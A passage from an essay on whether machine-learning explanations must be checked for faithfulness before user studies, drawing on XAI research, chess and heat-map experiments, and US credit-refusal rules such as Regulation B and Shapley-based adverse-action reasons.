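Bove and colleagues call explanations unstable if they change when the case has hardly changed. Suppose two loan applicants have nearly the same income, and an explainer attributes one refusal to income and the other to credit history. The explainer may have caused the difference. LIME, for example, uses randomly altered copies of the case, so its explanation of the same refusal can vary between runs. But the model may also have a sharp cut-off between the two incomes, in which case both explanations could be right.

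If the fault is in the explainer, the developer can use more copies or replace the random draws with a fixed procedure. If the fault is in the model, the explainer has described it correctly, and the lender has to decide whether it wants a model that treats such similar people so differently. Interviewing the applicants would not show where the fault is, because they would be equally confused either way.

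To find out whether the instability comes from the explainer or the model, the developer can run the explainer again on the same applicant. If the explanation changes, at least part of the instability comes from the explainer. If it stays the same, the developer can run the model on incomes between the two and see whether its behaviour changes where the explanations do. This comparison with the model is essential because an explainer can give the same wrong explanation every time.

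An explanation can also seem to contradict itself. For example, it may show an applicant's high income counting in favour of a loan and their high tax payments counting against it, although income and tax normally rise together. The model may have learned opposite effects for the two, or the explanation method may have split their joint effect badly.

Two explainers can also contradict each other. LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions, so Bove and colleagues expect them to differ even when both are faithful. If the developer has checked both for faithfulness and found no fault, the disagreement can be useful, for example as a reason to examine how robust the model is. Without those checks, one of the explainers may be wrong.

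The same goes for explanations that surprise an expert. Suppose a loan officer reads that a long credit history counted against an applicant. The explainer may have misreported the model, the model may have learned a chance pattern in its training data, or the officer may be mistaken about which borrowers default. Sokol and Vogt write that assessing the explainer separately makes it easy to tell a bad model from a mistaken expert. Calling it easy seems optimistic, since someone still has to find out whether borrowers with long credit histories default more often, but that question doesn't involve the explainer.

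Checking faithfulness is necessary for diagnosing problems with what an explanation claims, but much less so for problems with its form, so it is an exaggeration to call the check the basis for finding *any* other problem. Bove and colleagues themselves cite a design workshop for a diagnosis tool, where many doctors said they would rather see alternative hypotheses than a list of important features. That complaint is valid whether or not the list is faithful, and so is the complaint that a chart is unreadable.

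Their reasoning also applies to the model's accuracy. They count an explanation of a wrong prediction as misleading even if it is faithful, and they assume both accurate predictions and faithful explanations before discussing what users get wrong. A developer who follows their reasoning should therefore know how accurate the model is and how faithful the explanations are before starting a user study.

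### False explanations that help people

A second reason to check faithfulness first is that people can make better decisions with an explanation that is entirely false. In a hypothetical example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a system explains a text classifier's decisions by highlighting parts of the text. It highlights random content words, such as nouns and verbs, when the classifier is right, and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong.

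Suppose a classifier judges whether 100 film reviews are positive or negative, and gets 80 right. To explain these judgments, the system highlights random punctuation marks in the 20 reviews the classifier got wrong and random words in the other 80. Someone who always follows the classifier will get 80 right. Someone who finds punctuation an absurd reason, and picks the opposite answer whenever it is highlighted, will get all 100 right. A user study would record a great success, although the explanations were not based on how the classifier made its judgments.

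Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, would not expose this system either. Someone who can judge the reviews correctly and has noticed the pattern would predict that the classifier is right when content words are highlighted and wrong when punctuation is, and these predictions would all be correct. A removal test would expose the system, because deleting the highlighted words would affect the classifier no more than deleting random words of the same kind.

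The example is extreme, since the system needs information about when the classifier is wrong. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve people's performance to some degree. Such a correlation could easily arise by accident. Suppose an image classifier makes more mistakes on blurred photographs, and its explanations come from an edge detector that doesn't use the classifier at all. Sharp photographs would produce neater outlines, so people who trusted the classifier when the outlines were neat would tend to follow it when it was right.

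An explanation can improve users' decisions and still make false claims about the classifier. These claims matter once someone uses the explanation for another purpose, for example when a developer studies the highlighted words to find out why the classifier makes mistakes. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that faithfulness may not be required when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. The punctuation system would serve that user well, but a plain warning that the answer is probably wrong would convey the same information without the false claims.

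Faithful explanations can also make people perform worse. If a classifier gets most reviews right by counting exclamation marks, a faithful explanation will highlight punctuation, and people who find this absurd will reject the classifier's correct answers.

An experiment shows how people can benefit from an explanation whether or not it describes the system. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had online workers practise chess puzzles with an AI assistant that recommended moves. One group read empty explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous." Another read informative ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn," and a third read none. Everyone then solved further puzzles without help, with higher scores for solving them faster and in fewer moves.

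| Explanations during practice | Average score on the later puzzles |
|---|---|
| Informative | 0.129 |
| None | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.102 |

The group given informative explanations did significantly better than the group given empty ones, but not significantly better than the group given none. These results are tentative because the final comparison had only 20 to 25 people per group. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so a study that measured only satisfaction would have missed the benefit.

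The researchers had written the explanations themselves. An explanation that points out a fork helps people learn chess whether or not the program chose the move for that reason, so the higher scores are not evidence that the explanations were faithful. People who wanted to learn chess didn't need faithful explanations, but an engineer who wanted to understand the program would.

### What the results of a user study mean

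A developer should interpret a user study differently depending on whether the explanations were faithful. In the table, "better" means better than people who saw the model's output without an explanation.

| Faithfulness | People did better | People did no better, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| High | An accurate account of the model may have helped them | The explanation may have been unclear, irrelevant to the task, or true but off-putting |
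| Low | Something other than an accurate account of the model helped them | The explanation may have failed because it was false, so a true one might still help |
| Unknown | Either of the above | Any of the above |

Even when explanations are highly faithful and people do better with them, faithfulness may not be the cause, because any explanation might make people slow down and think. To rule this out, researchers could add a group that sees unfaithful explanations of the same length and style.

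The bottom row describes a common situation. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports a study with Feedzai, a financial start-up, in which fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases. Explanations from LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter did not improve the analysts' decisions compared with seeing only the model's score. This is good evidence that the explanations did not help as presented, but the article gives no faithfulness scores for them. A developer who wants to improve on the result therefore cannot tell from the article whether to replace the explainers, redesign the screen or give up on explaining the model to analysts.

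### Cost and harm

User studies take time from people who are hard to recruit. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán et al., 2025) covers 82 studies, 75 of which involved people with medical training. The average study had 34.5 participants, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. At Feedzai, the analysts had to take time away from their regular work to participate.

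With so few participants, the number of explainers a study compares matters. If 34 doctors are split evenly between four explainers, each explainer gets eight or nine. If automated tests can rule out two of the four beforehand, each of the remaining two gets 17, and the study has a better chance of detecting a real difference.

Whether the check saves money depends on its cost and on how many explainers fail. Suppose it costs a hundredth as much as a user study, and the developer will not use an explainer that fails. Checking first then saves money on average if more than one explainer in a hundred fails. Measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency takes only a few runs of the model per explanation, so the check can cost very little. But if it often rejects good explainers, the developer loses explanations that might have helped.

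A study can also harm its participants. In another experiment that Chen and Talwalkar describe, people matched documents, a simplified version of matching research papers to suitable reviewers. Highlights from popular explainers made them more confident, but their decisions were significantly worse than those of people who saw only the model's score. Bad matches in that experiment hurt nobody, but doctors who see false explanations while treating real patients may make worse decisions during the study and keep their false beliefs about the model afterwards.

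Checking faithfulness reduces this risk but does not remove it, because people can misread a faithful explanation. The matching experiment does not show that the highlights were unfaithful, since they may have accurately reflected a model that relied on the wrong parts of the documents.

### Separate tests for truth and usefulness

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different routes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare explainers to medical instruments. An X-ray can reveal a fracture and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a doctor a general understanding of someone's health. They want researchers to establish in the same way what each explainer is good for, in three steps:

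1. Define a specific problem together with the people who have it.
2. Select explainers that might help.
3. Evaluate them, with separate tests for faithfulness and usefulness.

In their example, a data scientist suspects that a model recognises tennis rackets by looking for the person holding one. The team first tests whether each explanation correctly shows how parts of an image affect the model's output. Next, it trains some models on data where two objects usually appear together and others on data where they do not, and checks whether the explanations reveal which models rely on the wrong object. Finally, data scientists try to pick out those models using the explanations.

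Chen and colleagues call the faithfulness test a "first-step sanity check" before more expensive tests of usefulness. They warn that passing it does not show that an explanation will be useful. Baer and colleagues have since found that some differences in correctness do not affect people's understanding.

The middle stage of the example simulates the real task. Chen and Talwalkar describe another kind of simulation, in which a machine-learning model replaces the person. This simulated user receives the same information as a human participant and learns to make the same decision. If it does no better with an explanation than without one, the explanation probably contains little information that would help. In the fraud case, simulated users gave results consistent with the disappointing study of real analysts.

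However, simulated users cannot replace a faithfulness check. A simulated user trained on the punctuation system would learn that highlighted punctuation means a wrong answer. The highlights help with the task, which is what this test measures, so the system would get an excellent score.

Sokol and Vogt base their proposal on software testing. Programmers test each component alone, then in combination with others, then as part of the whole application, and finally check whether the application meets its users' needs. Similarly, Sokol and Vogt want developers to use computation to test the explainer's output and user studies to test how they present it. They consider an explanation dangerous if it is effective but incorrect, and wasted effort if it is correct but ineffective. They add that separate tests keep error-prone explainers from distorting the results of user studies.

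They also hope that fewer user studies will be needed. They think that someone who invents a new way to compute counterfactuals only needs to test the computation, because researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly with people. This seems to conflict with their own warning that user study results often do not carry over to new settings. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' experiment often misread counterfactuals, so it would be risky to assume that people will understand those produced by a new method.

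Separate testing also lets a designer try out a chart with real users while an engineer is still testing the explainer, as long as the explanations in the chart are known to be true. Xuan and colleagues ensured this by explaining models that people can read directly. The designer would learn whether people understand the chart, though not whether the lender's explainer will put true numbers in it.

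### Three meanings of "first"

"Faithfulness comes first" might mean that developers should check it earlier, that an explanation must pass a faithfulness check before anyone relies on it, or that faithfulness matters more than anything else. The arguments support some of these claims more strongly than others.

Cost and harm are reasons to test faithfulness before running a user study. The punctuation example shows that researchers need to know how faithful the explanations were before they draw conclusions from a study, but it does not directly show that they need to test this before running one. If they have kept the model and the explanations that participants saw, they can test faithfulness afterwards and interpret the results just as well. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly describe the order of their own list of challenges, which runs from definitions and properties such as faithfulness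 to evaluation and use, as "a logical dependency rather than a research workflow".

If a developer presents explanations as true of the model, there is a strong case for requiring them to be faithful. Otherwise, the developer gives people false beliefs about the model and hopes that these do no damage. But the requirement has to specify what an explanation must be right about and how accurate it must be. Jacovi and Goldberg's phrase "sufficiently faithful" allows different thresholds. Engineers looking for a fault can tolerate some false leads because they can test each one on the model. A rejected applicant who receives one explanation and cannot run the model needs that explanation to be true.

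These arguments support treating faithfulness as a requirement, but they don't show that it is the most important property or that it is enough to make an explanation useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can be faithful and still useless, for example if it requires an applicant to be younger. They also describe a heat-map that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. If the radiologist has already found the lesion, the heat-map doesn't help them diagnose it or decide what to do next.

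### The objection that users should come first

Explanations are for people, but critics think researchers test them on people far too rarely. At a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, Simone Stumpf recalled that the original vision of explainable AI in 2016 was to give useful explanations to people without much knowledge of AI. Stumpf said that many studies nevertheless never involve people at all (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, *Explainability in Focus*).

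In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had terms such as "user experiment" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation with people.

The true share is almost certainly higher, because Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers, and a paper can report a user study without using those words in its abstract. The narrower reviews by Moshkovitz and colleagues and by Nauta and colleagues found 11% and 20%. But even 20% is low for a field whose purpose is to help people understand models. Some of the studies that Suh and colleagues found were also weak, with yes-or-no questions such as whether participants thought the system was explainable.

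A rule that puts faithfulness first could make this worse. Machine-learning researchers already favour tests of faithfulness over user studies, and the rule would let them justify stopping there. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers improve their scores on such measures without finding out whether the scores matter to anyone's work. And since tests of faithfulness conflict, a researcher could debate them indefinitely and never run a user study.

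This is a good reason to insist on user studies, but not to run them on explanations that may be false. How often researchers run each test is a separate question from which test should come first. To keep the faithfulness check from delaying user studies indefinitely, a developer can choose a test and a threshold in advance and move on to users once the explanation passes.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that comparing explanations with a dataset of known answers cannot be used in healthcare, because an explanation's success depends on the user and the context as well as on the model and the explanation. They are right about what success depends on, but their conclusion does not follow, because a failure in any one of these can be enough to make an explanation unsuccessful. A true explanation may still be useless to a doctor, but the doctor's needs have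 no bearing on whether it is true.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate finding out what users need from judging whether the finished explanation meets those needs. Developers should study needs before they build anything, since otherwise they may produce a faithful explanation of something users didn't need explained. Bove and colleagues also call for taking users' needs into account from the start, and Chen and colleagues begin with the people who have the problem. Once the explanation is built, developers should check that it is faithful before judging whether it meets users' needs.

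The Dagstuhl report gives an example of this order. One group planned an evaluation of a model that screens job applicants, and began by asking who would want to know whether it was fair. They thought applicants would benefit most from counterfactuals, while hiring managers and watchdogs would want to see whether the model used protected attributes such as gender. The faithfulness check should therefore test whether the change a counterfactual suggests would really reverse the decision, and whether the model really ignores gender when an explanation leaves it out. The group noted that a computer can measure the fidelity of the explanations without a user study, and then planned a study with people in each role.

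Despite Stumpf's complaint, another part of the same report gives the general rule. After researchers generate an explanation, "the first step is to assess its correctness", and only then should they evaluate its quality with users.

### What to do when an explanation fails the check

When an explanation fails a faithfulness test, the developer should first check that the test suits the claim. A rationale can correctly give one sufficient reason for a decision and still fail a test of whether the decision depended on that reason. If the explanation is false, a clearer chart or friendlier wording will only make people more likely to believe it.

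Sometimes the developer can repair the explainer. If it ignores how features interact, the developer can use a version that also reports their joint effects. For the loan model, that version would add that the missed payment and the high balance overlap. The developer can also narrow the claim and use the explainer only for the kinds of applicant for which it is faithful. The lender would have to identify those kinds of applicant before seeing which explanations looked right.

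A developer can also switch to a different explainer and check that one. But a developer who tries enough explainers will eventually find one that passes by luck. Testing that explainer again on new cases guards against this.

Some researchers change the model to suit the explainer. Bove and colleagues mention models trained to reduce the disagreement between LIME and SHAP, which they find paradoxical because an explainer is meant to provide insight into the model. This approach is defensible if the lender actually uses the new model and it predicts well enough. The explanations would still have to pass the faithfulness check, since LIME and SHAP can agree and both be wrong. Nobody would learn anything about the old model, which the lender may have used to make decisions for years.

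A more direct solution is to replace the model with one that people can read, as Rudin recommends. Moshkovitz and colleagues also prefer readable models where feasible, but point out that no readable design is known for many modern systems, including large language models. Steerling-8B suggests this is beginning to change. The new model's explanations would also need checking.

If none of this works, the developer can leave out the explanation. The fraud analysts did not do measurably worse when they saw only the model's score. People may also need help with the task more than an explanation of the model. In the document-matching experiment, Chen and Talwalkar's team highlighted similar passages in the two documents, without claiming that the model had used them. People made better decisions with these highlights than with the explainers or with the score alone.

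When people are owed a reason for a decision, leaving out the explanation is not enough. A rejected loan applicant cannot learn from a score alone what to change, and a false explanation could lead them to work for months on the wrong problem. A lender that cannot find a faithful explanation for its model should make these decisions with a model it can explain.

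## Is checking faithfulness a purely technical task?

Bove and colleagues put faithfulness first partly because they regard checking it as a purely technical task, which developers can do without end-users. A computer can do much of the checking, but someone must first decide what the explanation is supposed to be right about.

### Keeping people out of the test

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed rules for testing faithfulness that support a purely technical check. They say testers should not assess faithfulness by asking people to judge an explanation, by comparing it with labels people have provided, or by measuring how well people perform a task with its help.

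Some researchers reject people's judgements as a test of faithfulness because these measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Explanations also can't be checked against correct ones written in advance, because no one understands the model well enough to write them.

The rule about labels follows because an explainer also has to work when the model is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. A classifier wrongly calls the review negative because of the word "Iran", and would have called it positive if the film had been about Hawaii. People asked to mark the evidence for a negative verdict would choose "disappointed". If a tester scored explanations against those marks, an explanation that left out "Iran", the word the classifier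 relied on, would score best.

"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" rules out users' performance as a test of faithfulness, because an unfaithful system could easily pass. If an imaginary system highlighted punctuation marks whenever the classifier was wrong, users could learn when to distrust the classifier, even though the highlights didn't show how it made its decisions.

The rules still allow people to help measure faithfulness. Some explanations cannot make predictions themselves, so Jacovi and Goldberg mention forward simulation as a way to compare them with the model. Participants use the explanation to predict the model's output, and they are not asked whether they like it. Mayne and colleagues used language models instead of human participants. In either case, the score also depends on how the person or language model understands the explanation.

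### What readers take an explanation to claim

A heat-map is a grid of numbers and a rationale is a list of features, so neither is true or false until someone says what it means. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) separates evidence from interpretation for this reason, and argues that evidence has no inherent meaning.

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on social attribution examines what goes wrong when readers interpret an explanation in a way that does not fit the model. It borrows two terms from research on how people explain behaviour. Causal attribution is an account of the chain of events that led to a decision. Social attribution is the beliefs and goals that people read into that chain. For example, if a translation system keeps translating "doctor" as masculine, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although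 it has no explicit beliefs.

Their case study is a kind of model in which a selector picks some words from a text and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input. The explanation is not post-hoc, because the words are selected before the decision is made.

Training does not guarantee that the decision comes from what the selected words mean, although readers naturally assume it does. The selector could make the decision itself and signal it by position, for instance by picking words near the beginning for "positive" and near the end for "negative". To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the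 time for one model and 54% for another, where guessing would give 50%. They accept that this does not prove the predictors used the positions, but nothing in the models' design prevented them from doing so.

The selector could also base its verdict on one word and pass on another. If its developers had trained it to imitate people's marks, it might reach a negative verdict because of "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed". The predictor would receive only that word, so the explanation would count as faithful, but the reader would still be wrong about why the model's verdict was negative.

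Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want "aligned faithfulness", which requires the causal account to be accurate and the model to behave as readers take the account to imply. They list several ways readers might interpret a set of highlighted words, including as support for a decision the model had already made or as all the information behind the decision.

They propose a design that guarantees the first claim. The model decides using the whole text, the selector then picks some words, and a final step checks that the predictor makes the same decision from those words alone. For the loan applicant with all three problems, this step would accept the rationale "missed payment", which is enough for a refusal on its own, and reject "short credit history", which is not. Neither rationale contains everything that went into the score, so a reader would be wrong to treat either as a full summary.

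An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful to a model only once it has a fixed meaning. If a lender and an applicant understand "credit history" differently, they are reading two different claims, and one can be true while the other is false. Readers' beliefs help determine which claim to test, but they don't affect whether it is true, so the test should still exclude plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unethical to design explanations to be convincing, since a model that did this well would also give convincing explanations for its mistakes.

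### Different purposes, different requirements

The reader's purpose also matters. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers with investing experience to rate the importance of 12 qualities of an explanation, from 1 to 5, for several purposes. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or loan decisions, and the online workers all considered a personal investment tool.

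| Purpose of the explanation | Importance of faithfulness | Rank among 12 qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing the model | 4.66 | 1 |
| Improving the model (experts only) | 4.61 | 1 |
| Adjusting how the system works for oneself | 4.31 | 3 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.24 | 2 |
| Making a decision with the model's help | 4.22 | 3 |
| Finding out what the model can and cannot do | 4.10 | 4 |

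Faithfulness came first overall, but when respondents were getting to know a system, they seemed willing to give up a little of it for an explanation that was easy to understand. The differences are small, and Liao and colleagues warn that opinions about imagined situations may not match how people behave. Agreement with what the reader already knows, for example, came tenth of the 12 qualities, but it strongly affected how much experts trusted a model in Han and colleagues' experiment.

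These ratings concern how much faithfulness matters. The ratings for completeness, meaning that the explanation covers everything the model uses, are more relevant to what makes an explanation faithful. Completeness scored 4.28 for auditing and 3.34 for help with a decision. An auditor checking whether a lender uses gender will read a list of three features as complete, so an omission makes the list false. A loan officer may read the same list as three true reasons among many. A developer has to change the features that are not on the list to test the auditor's reading, but not to test the loan officer's.

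### The law on refusing credit

Lenders in the United States have to settle such questions in practice. Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issues the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and an official interpretation of them.

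According to that interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The law therefore requires the reasons to be faithful even when this makes them less plausible.

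An endnote to earlier CFPB guidance, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), said that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to validate their accuracy, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the reasons listed on its sample forms if those are not the accurate and specific reasons for their decision. Shanklin and colleagues report that the agency withdrew both documents in 2025 as part of a wider withdrawal of guidance. The Act and the official interpretation still apply. Lenders are no longer explicitly told to validate post-hoc explanations, but it is hard to see how those who use them could be confident that their reasons are accurate without doing so.

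The rules changed again in 2026, mainly on discrimination. A final rule from the CFPB (2026), in effect since July 21, amended Regulation B's provisions on disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programs. It removed the "effects test", which covered policies that look neutral but burden a protected group more than others. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the Act. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

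Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted applicants to learn how to improve their credit and to correct mistakes in their records. A lender that hid its real reasons would defeat all of these purposes, but the purposes do not determine exactly which true statements about the model belong in the notice.

### Compared with whom?

The official interpretation gives lenders considerable freedom. They need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. They can also choose how to find the reasons. One acceptable method is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants.

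The two methods can give different reasons that are both accurate. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for credit history and 12 for card balances. People who just passed average 15 and 22, while all applicants average 30 and 25. Compared with those who just passed, the applicant is 5 points behind on credit history and 10 behind on balances, so balances are the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 20 and 13, so credit history is the main reason.

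Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, developed a procedure for models whose factors interact. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a reference applicant, real or invented, whom the model would approve.
2. Calculate the difference between the two applicants' scores. The score is the log-odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default.
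3. Divide that difference among the factors using Shapley values, with each factor switching from the reference applicant's value to the refused applicant's.
4. Give the factors with the largest Shapley values as the reasons.

Nair and colleagues recommend treating closely correlated factors as a group, because switching them separately can create unrealistic applicants for whom the model is unreliable. But then the lender may not know which factor in the group to name. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a group for revolving credit, where a large contribution could reflect high utilization (the share of available credit in use), a high balance or a low limit.

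The procedure works with any reference applicant. Nair and colleagues discuss using someone with nearly ideal values, someone at a chosen percentile, or the nearest point at which the refused applicant would have qualified. Their illustration uses simulated data and sets the reference at the 75th percentile of every factor.

The choice of reference applicant strongly affects the explanation. The reference applicant has a 1.6% chance of default, the lender refuses anyone above 25%, and one refused applicant has a 29.4% chance. In log-odds, these are about −4.12, −1.10 and −0.88. The refused applicant missed approval by only 0.22, but the procedure divides up the whole gap of 3.24 between that applicant and the reference. More than nine-tenths of that gap lies between the reference applicant and the approval cutoff. The resulting reasons, mainly a short credit history and recent credit inquiries,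 explain why the applicant scored worse than a very safe borrower, but they may not be the best explanation of why the lender refused.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the threshold for approval. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused instead of approving, and to show applicants where they fell short. The first method in the official interpretation also uses people who only just passed as the reference. The argument is persuasive, but the interpretation also allows a comparison with all applicants, so the law does not require a reference near the threshold. Nair and colleagues point out that if the reference is the nearest qualifying point, it changes from one applicant to the next and may be hard to explain to customers.

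### Which reasons to name

Even with an agreed reference, the lender has to decide what makes a reason "principal". For example, in Shanklin and colleagues' hypothetical credit model, a short credit history and high utilization matter only in combination, while delinquency (late or missed payments) and credit inquiries each count independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
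|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. But if the applicant were 3.5 above the threshold, correcting either of the other two factors would be enough for approval, while correcting only delinquency or only inquiries would not. And if the high utilization were an error in the applicant's records, the notice would give the applicant no reason to look for it. A notice with four reasons would name every factor in this example, but most credit models have more than four.

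Shanklin and colleagues argue that ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails when either of two problems is enough for a penalty, as with the missed payment and high balance in the loan model. Correcting only one of them would leave the penalty in place, so neither would count as a reason. Credit history would be the only reason left, although correcting it would not lead to approval.

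Anyone checking an explanation of the loan model also has to choose whether it should explain the score or the decision. SHAP, too, ranks credit history first, although credit history never changes the decision for any applicant. Credit history is therefore the leading reason for this refusal if "reason" means a contribution to the score, but it is not a reason if the word means something that made a difference to the decision.

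Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice support a reference near the threshold but do not settle how to treat interactions. More computation would not help, because every number in the table is already exact.

### Dividing the work

The obvious compromise is to have people decide what an explanation should claim, have a computer test that claim, and then run user studies. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division when they ask researchers to define the problem with the people who have it. They add that "feature attribution" is not yet a precise goal. Someone still has to choose a baseline input and a notion of importance before anything can be measured. Both choices are in dispute for credit notices.

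Once these choices are made, the test can be simple. A lender might decide that its notices should mean "correcting these problems together would have led to approval". To test a notice, the lender would correct the named problems in the application and run the model again. For the loan applicant, "missed payment and high balance" passes because the score falls to 0.4, and "short credit history" fails because the score is still 0.6. The test satisfies all of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules because nobody's opinion of the notice affects the result.

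The weakness of the compromise is that applicants may not read the notice as the lender intends. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, people inferred information that the explanations did not contain, and a developer who tested only the intended meaning would have missed this. So before the test, the developer needs to run a small study of what readers think the explanation says, with no questions about trust or preference. If readers take the notice to mean something else, the lender can reword it or test the meaning they give it. If a later user study reveals another reading, the lender has to test again.

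Whoever chooses the claim may also choose a convenient one. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work on how ambiguity lets companies select explanations that are hard to contest. A lender could try several reference applicants and keep the one that gives the least embarrassing reasons, and those reasons would still be accurate. To prevent this, a regulator could set the claim, or the lender could publish its choice before seeing any results.

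Part of Bove and colleagues' premise holds without qualification. An explanation that gives weight to a postal code the model ignores is wrong on any reasonable reading, and so is one that stays the same no matter how the model works. Developers can find these faults without consulting anyone. An engineer who is looking for a bug and is the explanation's only reader can also write down its claim and test it without help.

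When other people will read an explanation, running the test is the only purely technical part of checking its faithfulness. Choosing what to test depends on the readers, the purpose and sometimes the law. Full user studies can still come after the test. For example, a lender has to know what applicants understand by "credit history" before it tests whether its notice explaining a decision is faithful, but it can find out afterwards whether the notice helps them.

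## Do more faithful explanations help users?

Developers who check faithfulness first will reject some explainers before any user sees them. If people understood models and made decisions just as well with unfaithful explanations as with faithful ones, the check would reject explainers for a defect that doesn't affect users. The check could even do harm if the explainers with the best faithfulness scores were also the hardest to use.

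Some explanations should be faithful whether or not that helps users. An applicant with a legal right to the true reasons for a refusal should get them even if false ones would be just as helpful. But a developer who has ten explainers and can test only two on users needs to know whether faithfulness scores are a good way to choose them.

### An experiment that varied correctness directly

Explainers differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot show what faithfulness does on its own. Baer and colleagues therefore built explanations that differed only in how correct they were. They generated wavy lines of 200 points and added a 30-point-wide bump to each line in a random place. A simulated AI labelled the line "Class A" if the bump was a peak and "Class B" if it was a valley. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily spot the bump. A heat-map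 showed them where to look but did not reveal the AI's label, so they still had to examine the line there.

Baer and colleagues split 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree into four groups. One group saw heat-maps that highlighted the bump. For the other three, they shifted the highlighted region sideways until only 85, 70 or 55% of it overlapped the bump. Each person practised predicting the AI's decisions on 20 lines, finding out after each prediction what the AI had decided, and then predicted its decisions on 20 more lines without feedback. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

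| Correctness of the heat-maps | Average accuracy in predicting the AI | Participants who could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 of 48 |

People clearly did worse with heat-maps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The result for 85% correct heat-maps was inconclusive. Accuracy was 0.066 lower than with fully correct ones, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.148 to a rise of 0.017, so the true effect could be nothing, or as much as about three extra mistakes in 20 predictions.

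Baer and colleagues found no meaningful difference in accuracy between people given heat-maps that were 70% correct and those given heat-maps that were 55% correct, and could rule out a fall of 0.10 or more. They suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. But the 70% group was already only 0.044 above guessing. A fall of 0.10 would have taken the next group below chance, which could happen only if the heat-maps consistently led people to the wrong class. Before accuracy reached this floor, it fell by similar amounts at each step (0.066 and then 0.081), so the results fit a steady decline about as well as they fit a threshold. On either reading, people coped poorly with errors, since even those with heat-maps that were 70% correct did little better than guessing.

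Correct heat-maps did not help everyone either. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower correctness therefore seems to have reduced the number of people who learned the pattern, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Baer and colleagues cannot say why so many people failed with correct heat-maps. Some may have looked only at the colours. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the heat-map when asked what pattern the AI used, and did not mention the line underneath.

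Of the 23 people in the 100% group who predicted well, only 12 named the AI's rule; nine named something else and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to put them into words, or they may have had a false theory that happened to work. Researchers often use forward simulation to measure whether people understand a model, but these answers suggest that someone can predict a model well and still describe it wrongly.

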